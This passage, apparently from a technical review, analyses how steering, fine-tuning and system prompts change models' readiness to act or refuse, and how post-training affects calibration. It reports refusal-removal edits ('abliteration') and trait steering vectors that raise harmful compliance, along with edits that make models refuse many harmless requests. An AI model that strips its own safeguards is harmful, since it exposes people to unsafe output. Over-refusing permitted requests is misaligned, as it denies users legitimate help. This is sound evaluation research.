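An edit can also be meant to change bias. Dong and colleagues wanted to change how readily a model acts without changing how well it recognizes that action is needed. Their main test was When2Call, in which a hit is a call to a software tool when the request warrants one, and a false alarm is a call when it doesn't. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal bias on this test. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini scored 65% and 64%, averaged over the two kinds of request, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it most of the time.

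They asked each model whether using some tool was a wise choice, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Their steering vector was the direction in the model's activations that best predicted its own "yes" and "no" answers. They steered along this direction on 600 When2Call requests and compared it with two random directions and one perpendicular to the steering vector, all of equal length.

| Model | Tool calls | c | Change in accuracy (points) | Shift in c, as a multiple of the largest comparison shift |
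|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% → 55% | 0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% → 29% | 0.78 → 0.59 | +0.2 | 3.4 |
| phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 50% | 0.10 → 0.01 | +0.5 | 0.2 |

(The last column uses the shift fitted across all the strengths they allowed, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the change in c shown.)

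In the published counts for Qwen3-8B, steering raised warranted calls from 244 to 251 out of 300 and unwarranted calls from 90 to 110 out of 300. This moved the criterion toward acting and lowered d′ slightly, from 1.41 to 1.32.

d′ stayed stable partly because, for each model, Dong and colleagues chose the steering strength that lowered c the most while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value. The result shows that such strengths exist, but it doesn't show that steering generally preserves discrimination. One reasoning model had no strength within the limit. In phi-4, accuracy fell by 3.8 points although the criterion hardly moved, so steering probably reduced the model's discrimination. Phi-4's shift toward acting also did not replicate when they chose the strength on half of the requests and measured the effect on the other half.

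Of the 16 models tested, 11 moved significantly toward acting, but only four passed every check: Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Command R. In Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, the shift was no larger than the largest shift from a comparison direction. In Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, the shift was well above those from the comparison directions, but it didn't change steadily with steering strength.

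A random direction of the same length as the steering vector is a lenient control. In a further experiment, Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which made the shift permanent. There, a random direction of equal length changed the logit difference between "yes" and "no" only 1/8 to 1/40 as much as the steering vector did. They therefore lengthened two random directions for each model until their effect on that difference matched the steering vector's. Four of the eight barely moved the criterion, and the other four made the model give the same answer to every question. None shifted the model toward acting while preserving its discrimination, which is much stronger evidence that the direction matters than a comparison at equal length.

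It is less clear what the direction controls, because when "yes" means "act", c combines a readiness to act with a preference for the word "yes". Reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, separate the two because "yes" then means not acting. After training, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often on the original questions and 11 points less often on the reversed ones. About 20 points of the change came from a preference for "yes", and only 9 from a readiness to act. Some of this readiness carried over to two tests without yes/no answers, where this model moved further toward acting than a version trained only to favor "yes".

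Steering toward acting lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and test, usually because the model already acted readily enough. When Dong and colleagues used 50 labeled examples to choose the direction and strength for each test, only one combination got worse. As with contrastive decoding, however, a simpler edit worked just as well wherever they could apply it. This edit added a constant, chosen in the same way, to the logit of one answer.

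### When the answer ignores what the model represents

Some edits do change discrimination. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested how well six base models and their post-trained versions, which had been fine-tuned into assistants, could judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUC of the log-odds of the two answers, so adding a constant to the log-odds or dividing them by a temperature could not affect it.

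Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated human text from AI text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper passages, meaning it tended to rate the human texts as more AI-like. Bias can't produce a negative d′, because it shifts the ratings of all texts equally without changing their order.

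Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Laubrock also told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, which should change only the bias. The criterion moved toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. But d′ also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, and the confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. So bias and discrimination are only approximately independent in these models, and a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ on a single prompt is weak evidence that an edit affected discrimination.

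In the same experiment, post-training increased the overall scale of the models' log-odds, which could be mistaken for a change in how they use the stated share. An ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 when the stated share goes from 20% to 80%. The base models raised them by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93, which seems to show that post-training made them give the stated share far too much weight. But the standard deviation of the log-odds within each kind of text also rose, from between 0.21 and 0.53 to between 0.61 and 2.89. Measured in these standard deviations, the response to the stated share grew much less, from between 0.9 and 3.3 to between 2.0 and 5.3.

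Post-training can also repair discrimination. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Classifiers could perfectly tell true statements from false ones using the base models' activations, but the base version of Apertus had a d′ of −0.88, apparently because it answered based on whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, its d′ was 4.54, the highest value possible on the test.

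Laubrock located these changes by copying activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. Halfway through the network, copying the activations for the text being judged had little effect on the authorship judgments, while copying those for the question and answer cue after it transferred the whole change. At that depth, the two versions represented the text similarly but produced different answers. In earlier layers of Apertus, the representation of the text also contributed to the change.

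A small amount of training can set the direction of this readout. Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labeled news articles. Its d′ on the newspaper passages rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On the chat messages it fell to −0.58, compared with −0.21, because the features that identify AI-written news differ from those that identify AI-written chat. A developer who tested this model only on news would have found a large gain in discrimination and missed that it did worse than chance on chat messages.

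## Refusal edits

Refusal tests have the same structure as the yes/no tests in the previous section. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm, so a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

### Refusing more without discriminating better

Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, and after an edit it refuses 98% and 31%.

Before: d′ = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and c = −(1.28 − 1.28)/2 = 0

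After: d′ = 2.05 + 0.50 = 2.55 and c = −(2.05 − 0.50)/2 = −0.78

The edit made the model refuse more often without making it any better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. A developer who tested only unsafe requests would see failures to refuse drop from 10% to 2% and might call the edit a success. But most requests in practice are safe. If 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe, the edited model refuses about one more of the 10 unsafe requests and 208 more of the 990 safe ones. An edit that raised refusals of unsafe requests to 98% while keeping refusals of safe requests at 10% would have raised d′ to 3.34.

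The gap between the two refusal rates is a poor substitute for d′. In this example it shrinks from 80 points to 67, although discrimination is the same. Joad and colleagues use this gap to judge how selective a steering direction is. They balanced their test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Both rates rose as steering got stronger, steeply for directions related to safety and more gradually for those related to unclear requests or tasks beyond the model's abilities. At high strengths both rates approach 100%, so the gap must close regardless of discrimination.

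Adding a refusal vector to every prompt seems to change mainly the criterion, c. In *OPIUM* (2026), one such vector cut the success rate of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B from 32.5% to 14.1%, and full compliance with harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. If anything short of full compliance with a harmless request counts as a false alarm, c fell from −0.15 to −0.69 and discrimination, d′, rose from 0.61 to 0.78. With about 320 prompts of each kind, sampling error could explain the rise in d′. The paper's own method, which optimizes the steering to spare harmless requests, left c almost unchanged and raised d′ to 0.89, but 27.5% of harmful requests still succeeded. *AlphaSteer* (2025) takes this further, with a vector that is close to zero on benign prompts and pushes toward refusal on malicious ones. Such an edit can improve discrimination, provided the model's activations already separate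 the two kinds of prompt.

Fine-tuning can improve discrimination too, though the evidence is mixed. *Refuse without Refusal* trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. One version was trained to answer the harmful requests with a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and the other with only the explanation. Both versions of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but the version trained on stock refusals refused 61% of the harmless requests in XSTest-Safe, compared with 29% for the other. These rates imply a d′ of 1.77 for the version trained on stock refusals and 2.61 for the other.

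On the paper's other pair of tests, the explanation-only model refused fewer harmless requests (40% versus 59%) but complied with more harmful ones (6% versus 2%). Its d′ was almost the same (1.81 versus 1.83), so the drop in refusals came entirely from a change in the criterion. These d′ values are imprecise because the paper rounds its rates to whole percentages, and z changes quickly near 0% and 100%.

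The definition of a refusal also affects the results. The 29% comes from a language model instructed to count evasive and partial answers as refusals. The figure is 19% under the paper's more lenient standard for harmful requests, and human raters put it at 26%. Using the lenient standard for both kinds of request would raise d′ from 2.61 to 2.93 without any change in the model's answers.

### System prompts and the readiness to refuse

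A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's request. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tests whether such instructions help models tell unsafe requests from safe ones or only change how readily they refuse. The study used eight kinds of prompt, with priorities such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each kind had three levels of detail (vague, explicit, and explicit with a fallback for doubtful cases), and each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open models answered the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost.

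The table gives partial η², the share of variance that each factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors.

| Factor | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | .942 |
| Kind of system prompt | .080 | .286 |
| Level of detail | .014 | .188 |

All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts, where c averaged 0.30, than under the "answer" prompts, where it averaged 0.55. Replacing vague prompts with explicit ones that included a fallback lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36. d′ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that could be due to chance. For a model with these average values, the explicit prompts would raise refusals from 75% to 80% of unsafe requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% of safe ones.

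The contrast between d′ and c is real but smaller than it appears in the table, because shares of variance depend on squared effects. The largest differences the paper reports between kinds of prompt are 0.25 for c and 0.21 for d′. Under the paper's formulas, random error affects d′ twice as much as c, so the d′ difference should be halved for comparison. That gives about 0.11, a little less than half the difference in c. Among the ten fully tested models, the kind of prompt accounted for .063 of the variance in d′ and .360 of the variance in c, so the small frontier samples don't explain the result.

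Some of the changes in d′ may not reflect changes in discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals as positive responses, so a model that answered an unsafe request with a clarifying question scored a miss. Prompts that asked for clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, which may be why they produced one of the lower d′ values, 2.28. A human rater agreed with only 72 of the 105 automatic labels checked.

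A system prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, so it isn't a model edit. The study still shows that a higher refusal rate is weak evidence of better discrimination. Its finding that discrimination stays fairly stable may not carry over to edits, because an edit can damage or rebuild the computations that separate unsafe requests from safe ones. In the table, average d′ ranged from 0.98 to 4.08 across 13 models with different weights. This comparison is rough because the models didn't all answer the same requests, but it shows that changes to weights can affect discrimination more than a change of prompt.

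An experiment outside refusal suggests how a steering edit might compare. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steered a vision-language model that judged from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. Adding a "fear" direction raised the share of unsafe buildings it flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, while a random direction of equal length and a "happiness" direction had no significant effect. The criterion c fell by 1.52, but discrimination, d′, fell by 0.49, and the published values imply that false alarms rose from none to 10 of 28 safe buildings. The fall in d′ is uncertain because there were no false alarms before steering, so the original d′ depended on a standard correction that replaced 0% with 1.7%. If the true false-alarm rate before steering had been 5%, d′ would hardly have changed.

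### Side effects of removing refusals

Removing refusals can change decisions on tasks where the model never refused. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compares two open models, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with versions that an outside supplier had edited to stop them refusing, a type of edit popularly called "abliteration". Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate about a Polish stock, then bet on whether the price would rise or fall. It also had to state its confidence from 0 to 1 and write one sentence against its own decision.

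With 60 stocks, 18 weeks and five repetitions, each of the four models made 5,400 decisions, for a total of 21,600. The unedited models never refused, so the edits had no refusals to remove on this task.

| Change after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
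| Concessive words such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

None of the models predicted prices better than a coin flip, so the extra bets that the price would rise reflected a change in answer bias, not in discrimination. They appeared both in weeks when the market rose (13.8 points for Gemma, 5.9 for Qwen) and in weeks when it fell (9.0 and 10.3). Fafuła acknowledges that the cause could be a general positivity unrelated to finance. Asking whether the price would fall would help show whether the edited models were more optimistic or just preferred one answer. The study also did not test a random edit of the same size, which might have had a similar effect.

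Removing refusals raised Qwen's confidence but slightly lowered Gemma's, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two changes don't overlap. A general loss of inhibition can't explain both results, because it should make models from either family state their views more confidently. The evidence is a little weaker than the opposite signs suggest, since Gemma's average fell by less than one percentage point. Its distribution changed more noticeably, with the share of decisions at a confidence of 0.60 or below rising from 16% to 30%.

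Fafuła also argues that the original models had no inhibition for the edits to remove, since they never refused. But inhibition might appear as hedging instead of refusal, and both edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty. The results therefore rule out a uniform rise in confidence, but not a loosening of style that differs between models.

In Gemma, stated confidence and words of doubt both fell, although lower confidence would be expected to bring more words of doubt. An edit can change the confidence number a model gives without changing its wording to match. The prompt also required a sentence against the decision however confident the model was, so the wording did not depend on confidence alone. Both edited models moved from naming uncertainty to making concessions, which may be a change of style. Counting the two groups of words together reverses the result for Gemma, whose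 total rose from 4.47 to 4.90 per 100 words, while Qwen's fell from 4.74 to 3.57. Gemma's lower stated confidence did not make its decisions less consistent. In all four models, repeated runs of the same case gave the same bet 91% to 95% of the time.

The study has one author, one supplier of edited models, one task and one language, Polish. Fafuła registered three hypotheses in advance and confirmed only the rise in up-bets. The second, about very low stated confidence, failed because almost no decisions were in that range. The result for the third, about words of doubt, is exploratory because Fafuła fixed the word list only after the run. The change in average confidence is also exploratory.

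An earlier pilot had suggested that the edit removed doubt, but Fafuła discarded it as contaminated because its two models had been compressed by different methods. In the main study, an outdated template garbled the instructions to the edited Gemma model, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it. The reported results exclude both sets of data. The two episodes show that a difference in software can easily look like a side effect of an edit.

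### What the first token shows

Researchers often measure refusal from the first token of an answer, which requires only one next-token distribution. This works because refusals tend to begin with the same few tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that "I" opened the large majority of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of hazardous questions and almost none of its other answers, which most often began with "The" or "To". For Qwen3-8B, the refusal openings were "I" and "As". The tokens have to suit the prompts, since a harmless request for a personal story could also produce an answer that begins with "I".

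In a study of refusal in 14 languages, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, use the score

log(total probability of refusal openings) − log(total probability of all other tokens).

This is the log odds of a refusal opening, and a developer needs to measure it on harmless requests as a control.

To limit side effects, they also rejected candidate edits that changed the first-token distribution by a KL divergence of more than 0.2. KL divergence measures how far the distribution moved, but not whether it moved toward refusal. A limit of 0.2, in natural-log units, would allow an edit to raise the probability of a refusal opening from 1% to about 12% on a harmless prompt. Averaging over prompts can also hide larger changes on a few of them. If the probability of a refusal opening rose from 1% to 99% on 2% of prompts and stayed the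 same on the rest, the average KL divergence would be only 0.09.

First-token entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible first tokens, regardless of their meaning. A model that is almost certain to begin with "I" has low entropy whether it continues with "cannot" or "can". *Refuse without Refusal* averaged this entropy over 250 prompts from each dataset and found that it was lower after training on stock refusals than after training on explanations alone, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones that sounded harmful. Any fixed opening would concentrate the distribution, so the lower entropy doesn't mean the model had become surer that the requests were harmful. The fixed opening may itself have caused some false refusals. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!", which isn't a refusal, before every explanation in the training data, false refusals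 on XSTest-Safe rose from 29% to 56%.

Both measures miss what happens later in the answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives the standard decomposition, in which the KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers is a sum over positions:

KL(whole answer) = KL(token 1) + average KL(token 2, given token 1) + average KL(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

The averages are over answers sampled from the distribution whose probabilities weight the KL divergence. First-token KL is only the first term. If an edit keeps "I" as the opening but changes the next word from "cannot" to "can", the refusal disappears without changing first-token KL or first-token entropy.

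Some answers start helpfully and refuse later. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gives the example of a model that offers to help with creative writing, then says it cannot generate fake reviews. In 31 such answers, the refusal began a median of 22 tokens in. Other refusals never use a standard opening. The explanation-only model in *Refuse without Refusal* answered a question about blowing up a house with "It is highly illegal and dangerous." A first-token score based on "I" and "Sorry" would probably count that as compliance, so it could show a large drop in refusals even though the model still refused 98% of AdvBench.

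Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use a somewhat broader measure. They average over the first four tokens of an answer and include only the part of the KL divergence that comes from refusal-related tokens,

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the probability of such a token without steering and q its probability with steering. Unlike full KL divergence, this can be negative, which means that steering has made those tokens more likely. It therefore shows the direction of the change, although a window of four tokens would still miss a refusal that begins at token 22.

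### False refusals from steering toward other traits

Steering vectors can change refusals even when they target something else. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models toward nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of benign requests as steering got stronger, while a self-awareness vector reduced them. Harmful requests were also generally less likely to succeed with the first vector and more likely to succeed with the second, so both vectors seem to have shifted the criterion for refusal.

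The likely reason is that the vectors overlap with the direction in activation space associated with refusal. For harmful requests that made no attempt to bypass refusal, the cosine between a vector and that direction explained 61% to 92% of the variance in the vector's effect, depending on the model. But removing the overlapping part of the vectors reduced their average effect by only 11% to 25% across all attack settings. The overlap is a good predictor of the effect but only part of its cause. Random directions can also raise harmful compliance. Later layers may recreate the removed part, or refusal may involve more than one direction, as Joad and colleagues argue.

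The paper describes general performance as virtually unchanged, but steering away from self-awareness raised the 7B Qwen model's MMLU score from 46.1% to 58.4%. That increase is large enough to need a separate explanation.

Li and Kasneci measured false refusals in three models steered with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. On ordinary instructions, the rate stayed within 2 percentage points of the unsteered model's. On harmless requests that sound risky, the largest changes came from the corrigibility vector in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding it lowered false refusals by 5.6 points, and subtracting it raised them by 6.1. These nearly equal and opposite changes fit a push toward or away from refusal much better than a general loss of confidence.

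Li and Kasneci also tried to repair the vectors by removing whatever made harmful requests more likely to succeed. Steering Llama with the corrigibility vector had raised the success rate of such requests by 18.4 points. A repair that also had to preserve the trait and limit false refusals reduced this increase to 1.6 points, with false refusals 1.8 points below the unsteered level. Dropping both requirements reduced the success rate by another 2.3 points, to 0.7 points below its level without steering. However, false refusals rose by 50.4 points, and the model refused about half of harmless requests.

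## Calibration metrics and what they can show about an edit

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer, and it is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% of them right. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

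A calibrated model usually becomes overconfident after an edit that sharpens its output or destroys some of its knowledge. A developer can often tell these two kinds of edit apart by fitting a temperature to the model before and after the edit and checking which differences remain.

### Four metrics

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers, n_m:

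ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

If every answer in a bin has the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into

Σ (n_m/N)(confidence_m − accuracy_m)² − Σ (n_m/N)(accuracy_m − a)² + a(1 − a),

where a is the overall accuracy. The first sum is the calibration error. The sum subtracted from it is the resolution, which is large when the model is right much more often in some bins than in others. The last term depends only on accuracy.

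Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. It penalizes confident errors heavily. On a yes/no question, the loss for a wrong answer is 0.9 if the model was 60% confident and 4.6 if it was 99% confident.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The section on answer bias used the same statistic, there called AUC, to compare questions calling for "yes" with questions calling for "no".

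### The metrics on 20 answers

Suppose a model answers 20 yes/no questions, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60% confidence. It gets nine of the first ten right and six of the second ten. Edit A doubles every logit, which is equivalent to setting the temperature to 0.5, and raises the two confidence levels to 98.8% and 69.2%. Edit B leaves the confidence levels unchanged, but the model now gets only seven of the ten answers it gives with 90% confidence right.

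| | Original | Edit A | Edit B | Edit A after refitting | Edit B after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.173 | 0.245 | 0.165 | 0.227 |
| Calibration part of Brier | 0 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Resolution part of Brier | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Log loss | 0.499 | 0.572 | 0.719 | 0.499 | 0.646 |
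| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The two edits have nearly the same ECE, but Edit B lowered accuracy, resolution and AUROC, while Edit A didn't change any of them. Edit A changes the temperature, which on a yes/no question can't affect which answer is more probable or which of two questions the model is more confident about.

With more than two options, changing the temperature still preserves accuracy but can change the order of confidence across questions. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 48%, 1% and 1% on one question, and 46%, 18%, 18% and 18% on another. If an edit doubles every logit, the model's confidence rises only to 52% on the first question, where two options are nearly tied, but to 69% on the second. If the model was right on the first and wrong on the second, AUROC falls although the edit was purely global. A developer should therefore compare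 AUROC on multiple-choice questions only after correcting for temperature.

### Refitting the temperature

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for miscalibration. Guo and colleagues divided all of a network's logits by one number, T, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out examples. For one image classifier with 100 categories, this cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which has thousands of parameters, raised it to 25.49%. They concluded that the networks' miscalibration was mostly one-dimensional.

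According to Mattei and Loureiro, the idea goes back at least to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used the same single number to check whether yes/no forecasts were calibrated. He tested the hypothesis that T = 1.

To use temperature scaling on an edit, a developer can:

1. Fit one temperature to the original model and another to the edited model, using the same held-out questions with known answers.
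2. Apply each temperature to its own model.
3. Compare accuracy, log loss and AUROC on a fresh set of questions.

Differences that disappear after temperature scaling came from a global change in confidence, while any loss of accuracy or AUROC that remains came from something else. In the example, the original model needs no correction, and scaling Edit A with T = 2 restores every metric exactly. Edit B needs T = 2.44, which repairs most of its calibration error but none of its lost accuracy or AUROC.

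The fitted temperature does not measure how much an edit sharpened the model. Edit B has the higher fitted temperature even though it did not raise the model's confidence. Its confidence became too high because its accuracy fell. The ratio of the two fitted temperatures, original over edited, equals the effective temperature defined earlier only when an edit is a pure change of temperature (1/2 = 0.5 for Edit A).

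Adding a constant to the "yes" logit is also a global change, but fitting a temperature alone won't correct it. The constant can lower accuracy, and it can also lower this AUROC because it raises confidence in "yes" answers and reduces it in "no" answers. For yes/no questions, it is better to fit a temperature and a constant together.

Fitting the temperature T can fail in two ways. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model gets every held-out question right, log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so a small, easy set of questions would make the model look underconfident. They suggest keeping T at or above 1, or adding a mild penalty. At the other extreme, if the correct answers have no higher logits on average than the wrong ones, the best temperature is infinite.

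*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar reason for fitting a temperature to every model in a comparison: differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change how much harmful content the models missed or how many false alarms they raised.

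### Models trained on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found the larger ones well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RLHF, but their calibration looked very poor afterwards. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three tests. This division reduces 99% confidence in one of two answers to 86%.

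One temperature worked on all three tests, which is good evidence that much of the change was global. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar result for behavior, in which RLHF models scored about the same on a gender bias test as an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature. A developer who compared the bias scores without adjusting for temperature might have concluded that RLHF had changed the model's attitudes. But they called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

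OpenAI reported the same decline a year later in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The pre-trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, but the match was significantly worse after post-training. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, which suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge. The report doesn't give a fitted temperature, which would test this.

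### Calibration after newer kinds of training

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the decline. It argues that ordinary pre-training removes miscalibration because it minimizes log loss. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss, and training would tend to find such an easy improvement. Training that maximizes a reward provides no such incentive to correct the model's confidence.

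More than 650 experiments measured calibration in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times. The answers were grouped by meaning, and the largest group's share was used as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, including very small ones, while post-trained models were often overconfident. In one Mistral family, the version trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) was significantly miscalibrated. The version with only supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes log loss as pretraining does, was closer to the base model.

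DPO has a more specific problem. Let Δ be the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred response and the rejected one. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is

−β σ(−βΔ),

where β is a fixed setting and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). It is negative for every finite Δ, so the loss always falls if the gap widens further, even when the model has no knowledge to justify it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, trained Mistral-7B this way for ten passes over the data. ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. With a cap on the gap, accuracy stayed at 47.6%, but ECE still rose to 0.363, so the growing gap isn't the only cause.

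The main experiment compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. ECE ranged from 0.017 to 0.097 for the base models and from 0.262 to 0.400 for the tuned ones. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair. A change in temperature can't explain that drop, because the models always gave their top-ranked tokens and temperature doesn't change which token ranks first. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6% and ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. If the tuned model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 72%, compared with about 55% for the base model. Lower accuracy therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 26 points of calibration error, and higher confidence accounts for the rest.

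The paper's headline figure is that wrong answers with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common. Sharpening alone could also produce a large increase, because it pushes both right and wrong answers over a fixed threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers above 95% rose from 1,406 to 4,996, while wrong ones rose from 38 to 596. The share of these confident answers that were wrong rose from 2.6% to 10.7%, a substantial increase but only a fourfold one. Comparing the same number of each model's most confident answers would be fairer.

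When Huang and colleagues gave the tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models, 51% of the increase in confident errors remained for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for a Llama model. They attribute most of the increase to the models' weights rather than to the chat format of the prompts, but these figures support that only for Mistral-7B.

They also report a loss of discrimination. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. This drop could reflect more than a change in confidence, but sharpening may have contributed. In a related test, they drew ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, sampling only from the tokens that made up the top 90% of the probability. At settings like these, a sharpened model will often give the same answer ten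 times whether its real confidence is 91% or 99.9%. Semantic entropy is then zero in both cases, and the ties pull the AUROC toward 0.5. Sampling the tuned models at a higher, fitted temperature would show how much of the discrimination returns.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, now the usual way to train reasoning models, has a similar effect on confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during such training. The model's average confidence on competition math problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse. The gain in accuracy may come from a new skill or from sharpening, as the next section discusses.

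The change doesn't always go in the same direction. In *Resisting Correction* (2026), RLHF reduced ECE from 0.65 to 0.28. That starting ECE is unusual, though, since most of the base models above were well calibrated.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes its own method but acknowledges that a single temperature remains a strong baseline for repairing these models. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a more flexible correction in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. They predict a separate temperature for each token because the shift after RLHF varies, and they report calibration 10% to 50% better than earlier methods. Per-token temperatures are useful for repair but not for diagnosis, because a freely varying temperature would hide a selective change.

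Other methods include calibration in training. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains the model to give a confidence with each answer and rewards both correctness and calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses the relative probability of two reserved tokens as the confidence and trains it directly. It reports that this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those it compared on math and programming.

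Developers of leading models rarely publish the calibration results needed for this kind of analysis. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* included calibration results, but later releases did not.

### Bins, small samples and topics

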